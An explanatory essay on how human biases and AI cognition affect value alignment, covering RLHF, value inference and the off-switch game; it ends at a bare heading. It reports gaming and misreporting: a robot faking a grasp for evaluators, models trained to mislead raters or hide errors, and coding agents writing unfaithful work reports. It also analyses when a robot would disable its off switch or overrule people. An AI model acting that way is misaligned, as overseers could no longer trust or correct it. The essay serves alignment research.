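# How differences between human and AI cognition affect value alignment

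## What is being compared, and why it matters for AI values

Value alignment means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system act on the values that the people it serves would endorse. Much of this work relies on human judgement. People decide what a system should value, check whether it acts on those values, and change it when it doesn't. Alignment can fail because human judgement errs in ways that psychologists have documented for half a century, or because AI systems often reach their results in ways that no person would.

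In a small case from 2017, it failed for both reasons at once. The AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots and game-playing programs without writing down a goal for them. A person watched two short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the one closer to what they wanted. The program fitted a reward function (a rule that scores behaviour) to these picks and practised to raise its score. It then selected new pairs of clips for the person to compare, choosing those where its predictions were least certain. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Another robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, instead moved its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators mistook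 this for a grasp.

The learning procedure had worked as designed. It rewarded whatever looked like a grasp to a person watching through one camera, and the robot learned to produce that appearance. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth.

### Specifying, checking and correcting

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers from a literature search that ran to November 2023. They found that some papers didn't define value alignment, and that the definitions in the others were "diverse and often shallow". They propose treating alignment as an ongoing process of identifying, operationalising and calibrating values. Identifying values means getting people to express them and deciding whose values count. Operationalising them means turning abstract values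 such as fairness into terms a system can use to make decisions in a given situation. Calibrating means evaluating the running system and adjusting it as circumstances and people change. In one of their examples, a social media user at first wants entertainment, which the recommender system provides, but later cares more about their mental health. If the system keeps prioritising entertainment, it becomes misaligned even though it hasn't changed.

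People who work on value alignment have three tasks. They specify values by conveying them to a system, check whether the system acts on them, and correct it when it does not. Correcting depends on checking, since a person who wrongly believes that a robot is grasping an object has no reason to intervene.

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar division for a single user's request. Someone who asks a coding assistant for a to-do app has to agree with it on what the app should do, may want a say in how the assistant builds it, and has to check whether the result works. Sometimes even experts can't check the result. The paper gives the example of the machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and concluded that they could not certify it.

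Values are also hard to specify because people seldom convey them directly. McKinlay and colleagues distinguish values, which are general and abstract, from goals, which apply a value to a particular situation, and from preferences, which rank one option above another. The robot's evaluators gave preferences between clips to convey a goal. Values such as honesty or fairness are more abstract than a goal, and a system that receives only preferences has to infer both the goal and the values behind it.

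### The limits of human judgement

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard such as logic, probability or consistency. Because biases are systematic, they don't tend to cancel out over many judgements as random errors do. In anchoring, for example, people's numerical estimates stay too close to the figure they started from. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who founded this line of research in the 1970s, attributed biases to heuristics, which are fast but fallible mental shortcuts.

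A shortcut may also be the sensible choice. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and limited minds do well to take the first option that is good enough, a heuristic he named satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give this thought a mathematical form. Of all the heuristics *h* that a human brain is able to run, the best one maximises

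$$\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)]$$

Here *u*(result) is how good the resulting decision or belief is for the person, *t_h* is the time the heuristic takes, *ρ* is the mental resources it uses, and *λ* is what those resources would be worth elsewhere. The classical theory of rational choice has only the first term. Adding the second makes anchoring a question of when to stop adjusting. A person adjusts a first guess step by step, and because each step takes time, it can be better to stop before the adjustment is complete.

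The evidence for this view is uneven, and Lieder and Griffiths write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are". In planning experiments they review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time taken, although they matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from a computer search for optimal heuristics, which found one that psychologists had not described before. In a follow-up experiment, people used it on the kind of problem for which it is optimal. However, researchers can revise the assumed mental costs when the model does not fit, and with enough freedom to do so, they can make almost any habit look sensible.

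Their example of satisficing shows why this matters for AI. A person who wants to win at least $5 has seven gambles to choose from. The second pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so they take it and never look at the other five. A system that assumes choices reveal values would infer that this person prefers the second gamble to the third or the seventh, while a system with a correct model of satisficing would infer only that the second gamble was good enough.

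### How a language model comes to its answer

Much current work on alignment concerns language models, AI systems that developers train first to predict text and then to answer and act as the developers want. The first stage uses a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model represents as lists of numbers. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model at this stage continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of further questions.

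Developers therefore show the model requests together with answers that people have written, and train it to produce similar ones. Preference training comes next. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), applies to text a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Raters compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score, with higher scores for the kind of answer that raters preferred. The language model then generates new answers, and developers train it to produce more of the kind that score well. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, because a model trained only to raise its score can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

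The score is a proxy for the raters' approval, which is itself a proxy for quality. Training can therefore reinforce mistakes that raters make consistently. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found in experiments that people judged a model's answers less accurately after the model was trained with RLHF than before.

Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers reinforce this by training models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems, and rewarding attempts that reach the right answer. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so a longer chain allows more computation on the question.

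In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that much of what is typical of human thought comes from limits on time, computation and communication. A person learns from well under a million hours of experience, thinks with one brain of fixed capacity, and cannot copy its contents into anyone else's. These limits, he argues, are why people learn quickly from few examples, break problems into parts, and need language and teaching. Machines do not face these limits in the same form. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, trained on over 400 billion tokens, a modest amount by current standards. Griffiths estimates that a person would have to talk nonstop for more than 5,000 years to produce that many words. Developers can also buy more computing power and copy what one system has learned directly into another.

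Language models have other limits. A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, and when it resumes a long job in a new session, it must rely on records of earlier sessions to know what was done. In the usual designs, it uses about the same amount of computation for each token, whether the token is a comma or the answer to a hard calculation. Most of what it has learned about the world comes from text and pictures that people made. A model that learns from human writing and human approval may pick up human biases along with human knowledge, which makes it harder to draw a sharp contrast between human and machine. These limits alone are not enough to predict which errors a model will make.

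### Three mismatches

One mismatch is between people's choices and their values. The evaluators wanted a grasp but chose clips of a hand in front of a camera. People make such choices because they satisfice, are biased, or lack information. Asking them for their reasons helps but does not remove the mismatch. McKinlay and colleagues suspect that the values that drive choices are not quite the ones people report. In a study they describe, a program estimated users' rankings of their values only slightly better from both choices and stated reasons than from the reasons alone. Theorists often allow for the gap with the rationality parameter β, which measures how reliably a person picks the option they value more. The mismatch causes problems mainly in specifying what the system should do, and in training it spreads to everything the system learns.

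Human and machine reasoning can also differ. Griffiths illustrates this with the Rubik's cube. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the shortest path in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They rely on memorised sequences and on intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, and these goals let an onlooker see how far the solver has got. The shortest path offers no such signs of progress. Go experts likewise could not find the purpose behind particular moves in AI play that seemed alien to them.

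An unfamiliar method is not necessarily a bad one. Move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, surprised experts, but Terry and colleagues recall that detailed analysis then showed it to be excellent. The danger for alignment arises when the person checking cannot tell whether a strange move is good or bad. It is less clear how far these examples apply to language models, because the Rubik's Cube and board games have exact rules and a clear end, whereas a language model writes out its subgoals in ordinary prose. Its chain of thought can read much like a person's, which makes it easy to follow, but it may not accurately record how the model reached its answer.

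People's beliefs about a system may also differ from how it works. Terry and colleagues point out that icons and menus show users what a conventional program can do, while a general-purpose chatbot offers few such signs. They therefore treat matching users' expectations to the system's abilities as part of alignment. Beliefs about coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own, often rest on the report the agent writes when it finishes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 such reports from real sessions with developers and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). In one case, an agent had to repair a database that was missing tables. It added code and reported that the tables would now exist in time. But the new code discarded every command it was given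 because each began with a comment, and the user discovered this only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

That user checked the work and so, unlike the robot's evaluators, did not wrongly approve it. Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful when it goes beyond what the agent's records establish, so some of the 37% may be true. Even so, if these sessions are typical, a developer who accepts such reports without checking them against the records will be relying on an unsupported statement in more than a third of cases.

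It matters in practice which mismatch one tries to fix. The white lines in OpenAI's videos corrected the evaluators' beliefs about where the robot's hand was, without making the robot reason more like a person. The evaluators could then choose according to what they had wanted all along.

Only research with people can establish how much each mismatch matters in practice, and it was slow to arrive. McKinlay and colleagues report a "significant shortage of empirical testing" that involves both humans and AI systems. Most evaluations in their sample relied on simulations or theoretical proofs, often in scenarios the researchers had devised themselves. Studies that included people mostly modelled users' values and preferences, which is part of specifying. Only two had people explore or interact with a system in a way that was relevant to its alignment. Sanneman and Shah studied how well people's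 goals matched an agent's reward function. Nikolaidis and colleagues paired people with a robot that could override their preferences. The teams performed better when the robot adapted to its partner's degree of cooperation than when it just obeyed, though the study was about trust.

The review probably undercounts relevant work because a single person coded the papers, its database omits most workshops and many computer-science conferences, and its cut-off date excludes later experiments on language models. But it found much work on learning what people want and little on whether they can tell that they have got it. That imbalance fits the field's history, since the field grew up around the theoretical problem of inferring a person's values from their choices.

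## Theory: can values be inferred from imperfect human choices?

To infer what people value from what they choose, a system needs a rule that connects the two. If people always took the option they valued more, a single choice between two answers would settle which was better. People are less reliable than that, so theorists assume only that a person is more likely to pick the better option, and that the likelihood grows with the difference in value:

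$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of A and B, which measure how much the person values each, and β is the rationality parameter. With a reward gap of 1, a person with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, and a person with β = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the chance of a mistake approaches zero. Statisticians call this formula, published in 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. AI researchers call a person who follows it noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational. Economists have used a closely related model since the 1970s, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the connection between that model and the methods that train language models on preferences.

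The rule is useful because it also lets us infer rewards from choices. If β is 1 and people pick A 73% of the time, A's reward must exceed B's by 1, since no other gap produces that percentage. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a proof that choice frequencies for all pairs of possible courses of events fix the value of each one, up to a constant added to all of them. Such a constant changes no decision, so a system with enough comparisons could determine how to act. Nobody observes β directly, and a 55% choice rate fits a gap of 0.2 at β = 1 and a gap of 1 at β = 0.2 equally well. But a wrong β only scales all the rewards by the same factor, which preserves their order. A more practical limit is that comparisons reveal reward differences only for the kinds of options that raters compared.

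Some noise in a person's choices helps an observer infer their values. A perfectly reliable person who prefers A to B picks A every time, whether the difference in value is 0.01 or 10. A noisy person sometimes picks B, and how often they do so shows how strongly they prefer A. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) formalizes this for someone who is still learning to choose well. If an observer knows only that the learner's losses become negligible over time, the observer can find the learner's favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the rest. If the learner is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can recover the rewards, with an error that depends on how often the learner visited each situation. But a Boltzmann-rational person knows exactly what each option is worth to them and errs only when choosing, which is a strange picture of human error.

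### Errors that do not average out

With enough data, independent random errors in human choices average out. Even if each rater prefers the better answer only 55% of the time, the majority of 1,000 independent comparisons will favour it more than 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose answer A is worse than answer B by 0.5, but A is longer, and its length adds 1 to its appeal. Raters with β = 1 see A as better by 0.5 and pick it 62% of the time, but they would pick it only 38% of the time if length had no effect. Collecting more comparisons brings the inferred gap closer to +0.5, which makes the wrong ranking look more certain. A language model trained on this reward would gain 1 by padding an answer and only 0.5 by fixing whatever made A worse.

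Choosing another β for the whole data set doesn't help, because A comes out ahead at every positive value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore replaces the single fixed β with one that changes in situations where psychologists have found that people choose less rationally. Experiments would have to measure how strongly real raters favour length. The arithmetic shows only that if they do favour it, the standard model can attribute the effect only to the reward.

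Many familiar habits have the same structure. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats choices as values plus noise will infer that this person values smoking, and will accurately predict that they will smoke tomorrow. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that the inferred values are right. A company that learns from clicks has the same problem when users click on things they wish they hadn't.

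### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

The natural remedy is to infer people's biases along with their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour does not contain enough information to do this, however much of it a system observes.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a reward function *R*, which captures what the person wants, and a planner *p*, the process that turns wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and laziness. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the person's behaviour, π = *p*(*R*), and an observer sees only π. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation. Watching the person would teach it nothing more, so its only remaining task is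 to split π into *p* and *R*.

Any behaviour is consistent with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof is simple, since one such planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

For example, suppose a canteen puts cake by the till and fruit at the back of the room on some days, and swaps them on others. One customer always takes whatever is by the till. An assistant that has watched these choices for years now has to fetch the customer's lunch.

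| How the customer turns wants into choices | What the customer wants | What to fetch when cake is by the till | What to fetch when fruit is by the till |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes what they want | Cake on cake days, fruit on fruit days | Cake | Fruit |
| Gives in to cake when it is close | Fruit every day | Fruit | Fruit |
| Can't be bothered to walk to the back | Cake every day | Cake | Cake |
| Takes the opposite of what they want | Fruit on cake days, cake on fruit days | Fruit | Cake |
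| Acts from habit | Nothing in particular | Either | Either |

Every row predicts the customer's behaviour perfectly. Between them the rows recommend every possible pair of lunches, so the observations have ruled out nothing.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the person's behaviour, so the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. But some absurd pairs are hardly any longer, because they need only that program and a few extra lines. In one, the person wants nothing. In another, they want precisely whatever they do, and in a third, they are averse to precisely whatever they do and always choose the worst option.

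A sensible account of a person must also state how far each bias distorts each choice, for example why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It must also settle questions on which people from different cultures, or the same person on different days, disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is therefore longer than the absurd ones, but they do not prove this and label it a conjecture.

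Another part of their result does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the right planner and the right reward gives a person who wants the opposite of everything and a planner that treats every reward as its negative. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the description grows by a line or so. Even if some further principle ruled out the absurd pairs, a person's values and their exact opposite would still give almost equally simple explanations of the behaviour.

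Program length is a debatable measure of simplicity because it depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the right pair the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no generally accepted definition. The restriction seems fair, because someone would already have to know the right pair to design a language that favors it. They also show that simplicity still fails to single out the right pair when the measure includes a program's running time as well as its length.

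### Whether psychology can break the tie

One reply is that we already know something about people before we try to infer their values. Psychologists know a good deal about planners, the processes that turn wants into actions, and no one choosing food in a canteen does the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wants and lapses, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that did not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as acting reasonably.

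We can clearly rule out some rows of the table using psychology, such as the one where the customer always takes the opposite of what they want. But temptation by nearby cake and reluctance to cross a room are both common human failings, and they lead to opposite conclusions about what this customer wants.

An experiment might separate them. If the canteen put both dishes at the same distance and the customer took the fruit, most people would conclude that cake had been a temptation. Being able to change the situation is an advantage over only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which concerns users with confirmation bias, notes that a passive observer cannot distinguish a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in a rescaled one. Still, the canteen experiment settles the matter only if we assume that choices at equal distance express what a person really wants.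 A customer who prized spontaneity could object that they value the cake they grab on impulse, and that the calm choice is the distorted one.

It can be hard to tell a bias from a value. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview by Davey (2018), Owain Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. He asks whether that is a bias or "your value of living for the moment". Experiments on bias often leave such questions open because they can show that someone's choices contradict each other without showing which choice to keep. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1974 work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

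Resource-rational analysis, which treats heuristics as good use of a limited brain, could also supply assumptions about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it will be enough. Working out which computations were optimal in the environments where human minds evolved looks extremely hard, and the approach as they describe it wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals.

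One could also look at how a person reaches a choice, not only at the choice itself. In an example from their appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confident play that he holds the better hand. These two possible rewards are exact negatives of each other, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, one could check whether it based the decision on the cards or on Bob's manner. With a human Alice, someone must first work out which of her brain activity represents the cards.

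The reply from psychology can therefore narrow the candidates a great deal where people agree on what counts as a mistake. Where they disagree, a designer who labels a habit as a bias is making a value judgment on the user's behalf.

### Building biases into the model

Evans and colleagues tried to build the right bias into the inference by hand. They chose hyperbolic discounting, in which people multiply a reward's value by a factor such as 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the delay in days. Such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them today. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they prefer the $110, but on day 30 they switch to the $100.

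In the simulations, characters walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. One takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in to the temptation to stop there. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Given the path, the program computes the probabilities of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise. In one test, the character ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. A model without discounting inferred a preference for donuts, while the model with discounting gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the cafe.

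The researchers then asked 50 people about the same three episodes, and 54% thought that the character preferred the cafe. This is weak support, because the margin of error was seven points, so people may have been evenly split, and because agreement with human guesses is a poor test of whether an inference is correct. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. A further experiment with 120 people gave firmer results. When participants knew that the character usually went to the cafe, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the paths.

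Researchers who choose a bias by hand to explain someone's behavior can also choose the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take. A system that assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could do it again.

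Shah and colleagues therefore had a neural network learn the planner from data. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they added assumptions. All versions of their method assume that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. One version also gives the system the true rewards for some tasks, and another assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They tested the method on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator moving around small grids, and measured how much of the available reward a system would collect by acting on what it had inferred.

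The system did better when it learned the planner than when it assumed one. When it learned the planner, it collected on average about 90% of the maximum reward if it knew some rewards and 86% if it started by assuming near-optimality. With the same network but an assumed planner, it collected 80% if it took every demonstrator to be noisily rational and 67% if it took them all to be perfect. Without the starting assumption of near-optimality, the 86% fell to about 3%. This is roughly what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since nothing then steers the system away from the absurd pairs.

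The network was also an imprecise planner. When demonstrators were optimal, an exact model of optimal planning led to 98% of the maximum, against about 87% for the learned planners. But the exact model's result fell to 9% when the demonstrator was optimal apart from noise. This suggests that a precise model of a person is useful only if it is nearly right. The demonstrators were simulated, with one bias each and the same habits across tasks, whereas Shah and colleagues note that real people probably have different biases for different tasks.

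If a system models a person's bias correctly, the bias may help it learn what the person values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from optimal planning, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. In small random environments, a system that knew the bias sometimes learned more about the person's reward than it could have learned from a perfectly rational person. This happened with at least one setting of every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses.

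For example, a far-sighted driver who has to merge into traffic merges the same way whether they care a lot or a little about speed, because merging is best in either case. A driver who plans only a moment ahead merges if they care little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot. When Chan and colleagues gave their system four candidate rewards, it got about half of the information it needed to single one out from watching the short-sighted driver, and almost none from watching the far-sighted driver.

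In the same simulations, when the system treated biased people as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because the large one is too far ahead for them to consider, and the system concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good. The system could make the same mistake about the satisficer who takes the second of seven gambles. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. Psychologists therefore don't need to measure each person exactly, but they do need to know roughly how people go wrong, because behaviour alone can't reveal which type of bias is the right one.

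### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the cases so far, the person knew what they were choosing between, but OpenAI's evaluators did not, because the camera hid the gap between the robot's hand and the object. Lang and colleagues worked out what preference training does in general when raters see only part of what a system did.

In this model, the rater makes some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the behaviour that is better on average under that belief. The standard training method ignores this step and treats the rater's choices as judgments of what actually happened. With unlimited data, it therefore learns to score behaviour by how good it looks to the rater, and trains the system to behave in ways that look good.

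Suppose an assistant has a 50% chance of successfully installing some software. Success is worth 2 to the user, a failure with a visible error message is worth −1, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −2 because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. When the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failure, and puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%. The rater therefore values an empty log at −0.4, which is better than the −1 for an error message. As a result, attempting the installation and hiding any errors appears to be worth 0.8 on average, when it is actually worth 0. Attempting it and showing any errors is worth 0.5 on average, and the rater values this correctly. Training on the rater's choices will teach the assistant to hide errors unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden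 failure at 50% or more when the log is empty.

Lang and colleagues prove that such trouble takes specific forms, assuming that the same events always produce the same observations. If the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not actually the best, it must show what they call deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the system's apparent score rises, and the rater overestimates its performance by more than they would have with the best behaviour. In overjustification, the system gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

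Making raters more sceptical does not always solve the problem, because too much scepticism leads to overjustification. In another of their examples, a successful installation produces no message by default. If the rater suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the installation, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the user doesn't want to see.

The training method could instead account for what raters can see and what they believe. In three of four small simulated tests, this led to the best behaviour where the standard method had failed. But raters' choices sometimes don't contain enough information to infer their values. If a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors along the way, raters' choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. A reward function can then give an enormous value to success with suppressed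 errors and still fit the feedback perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove that, without such ambiguity, small errors in modelling the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. They also assume that raters are noisily rational apart from their limited view, an assumption they describe as optimistic.

### When a system should accept correction

A system that has inferred the wrong values can still do little harm if people are able to stop it. Whether it has reason to let them stop it depends on what it assumes about their judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this in a simple model with one person and one robot. The robot wants to benefit the person but is unsure whether the action it is considering would do so. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it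 or press the off switch. Acting at once represents every way of getting round human control, including disabling the switch.

Say the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, deferring is worth 0.6, because the good actions go ahead and the bad ones don't. If the person errs at rate *e*, deferring is worth

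$$0.6(1 - e) - 0.4e = 0.6 - e$$

Deferring therefore beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability *q* of at least one half, it should defer only when *e* is below 1 − *q*, meaning that the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. At *q* = 0.95, the robot should not defer to a person who errs one time in ten. A robot that is completely certain will defer only to a person who never errs.

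Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more general versions. With a perfectly rational person, the robot never does better by disabling its switch, and it does strictly worse if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. With a noisily rational person, its incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and with how closely the person's permission tracks the value of the action. They acknowledge that deferring is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

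A robot that is rightly confident helps the person by going ahead, but one that is confident and wrong is dangerous. The length example shows how this could happen. A system that learned from a million biased comparisons would be almost certain of the wrong order, and it would treat people's corrections as human error.

The direction of the person's errors also matters. If the person approves every action, deferring is worth 0.2, the same as acting alone, so the off switch adds nothing. If the person blocks good actions because they look strange, as experts might have blocked AlphaGo's move 37, the robot has a reason to stop deferring. Both are systematic errors, which the noisy model leaves out. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five summary statistics. In a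 later variant, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot first learns from preferences the person communicates. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it remains uncertain about what they want.

Designers shouldn't make a system as uncertain as possible about what a person wants, because then it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this problem got worse as the robot had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from that person. If it could learn this elsewhere, it might do better to disable its off switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

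Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extend the question to a robot that receives a long series of orders. It can carry out each one, or treat the orders as evidence of what the person wants and do what seems best. They prove that with a correct model of the person, inferring never does worse on average than obeying, and that the ideal robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As this robot learns, it eventually follows only optimal orders. The less rational the person, the more they eventually gain from being disobeyed. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that, by this argument, a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them.

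All of this assumes the robot's model of the person is correct, and Milli and colleagues warn that with a bad model the "autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret". Imagine a car whose model of its passenger includes only travel time and fuel. The passenger wants to see a lake, so they ask for the middle of three routes, which is exactly halfway between the other two in both time and fuel. No weighting of time against fuel makes that route the single best, so the car overrules the passenger. Milli and colleagues found that robots obey too little when their models leave out something the person cares about, and obey more when their models include irrelevant factors. They recommend erring toward the model that includes more.

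They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is inadequate. If the model is adequate, a robot that acts on whichever values make the person's orders most probable should obey nearly every first order it receives. If its calculations favor refusing the first order, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey.

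## The same reasoning tests given to people and to language models

Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that a system can learn a lot from watching a biased person, provided it knows roughly how that person goes wrong. Language models seem well suited to this because their training text contains a huge number of human mistakes, along with psychology textbooks that explain them. But the models may also repeat those mistakes.

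That possibility matters most when a person checks a model's work. If both find the same bad argument convincing, neither will reject it. If they make different mistakes, each could catch the other's, as long as the person has some idea where to look.

Researchers now give language models reasoning tasks that psychologists have collected over decades, each with a right answer and a typical wrong one. Scores alone don't show whether a model makes the same mistakes as people. In a task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its other side. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D, but they pick the 3 far more often than the 7, although nothing behind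 the 3 could break the rule. A model that picks D and 3 makes this usual human mistake, but it gets the same mark as a model that picks F and 3, an answer people seldom give. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, therefore graded each answer both on whether it was correct and on whether a person might have given it.

### A believable conclusion that does not follow

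If all students read, and some people who read also write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, though many people think it does. An argument is valid only if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Suppose a village has three residents, all of whom read. Two are students who never write anything, and the third is a retired judge who writes essays. Both premises are true in this village, but the conclusion is false.

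If we replace "write essays" with "are professors", the argument has the same form and is just as invalid, but people are much less likely to accept that some students are professors. Psychologists call this a content effect, because what the argument is about changes how people judge its logic. In experiments from 1983, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments because the conclusion was hard to believe, though less often.

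For *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems of this kind so that models could not have memorised them. They gave the problems to people and to models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Every model, like the people, judged syllogisms more accurately when logic and belief supported the same answer. Models also tended to get wrong the syllogisms that people often got wrong, even among problems with the same validity and believability.

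Content mattered less on easier problems. When completing a sentence that began "If puddles are bigger than seas", people and models usually chose the logical ending, that seas are smaller than puddles, and content made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Earlier studies had found that people do much better on Wason's cards when the rule is a familiar social one, such as that drinkers must be at least 21. In Lampinen and colleagues' new card problems, people and most of the models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. But the largest models did much better on the cards than people did, and made different mistakes. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants did not reliably beat chance on the cards, although those who took longer did better.

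Developers have since replaced those models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 newer ones on 40 handwritten syllogisms and three variants of each. Twelve of the 14 did better when logic agreed with intuition. The gap was under 2 percentage points in the best models and reached 46.9 points in the weaker ones. That is roughly what one would expect if test-takers fall back on believability when they can't work out the logic. It may also mean that the gap would widen again in the best models on problems too hard for them. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work that found content effects outside syllogisms, in propositional logic, which deals with words such as "if", "or" and "not".

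Researchers still treat the effect as a live problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition in which systems judged 960 syllogisms and received the score

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}$$

CE is the size of the system's content effect. A system with no content effect scores its full accuracy, because ln 1 = 0, and any content effect lowers the score. The FregeLogic team combined a language model with formal verification, which checks the form of an argument without regard to what its words mean.

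### Surveys of many biases

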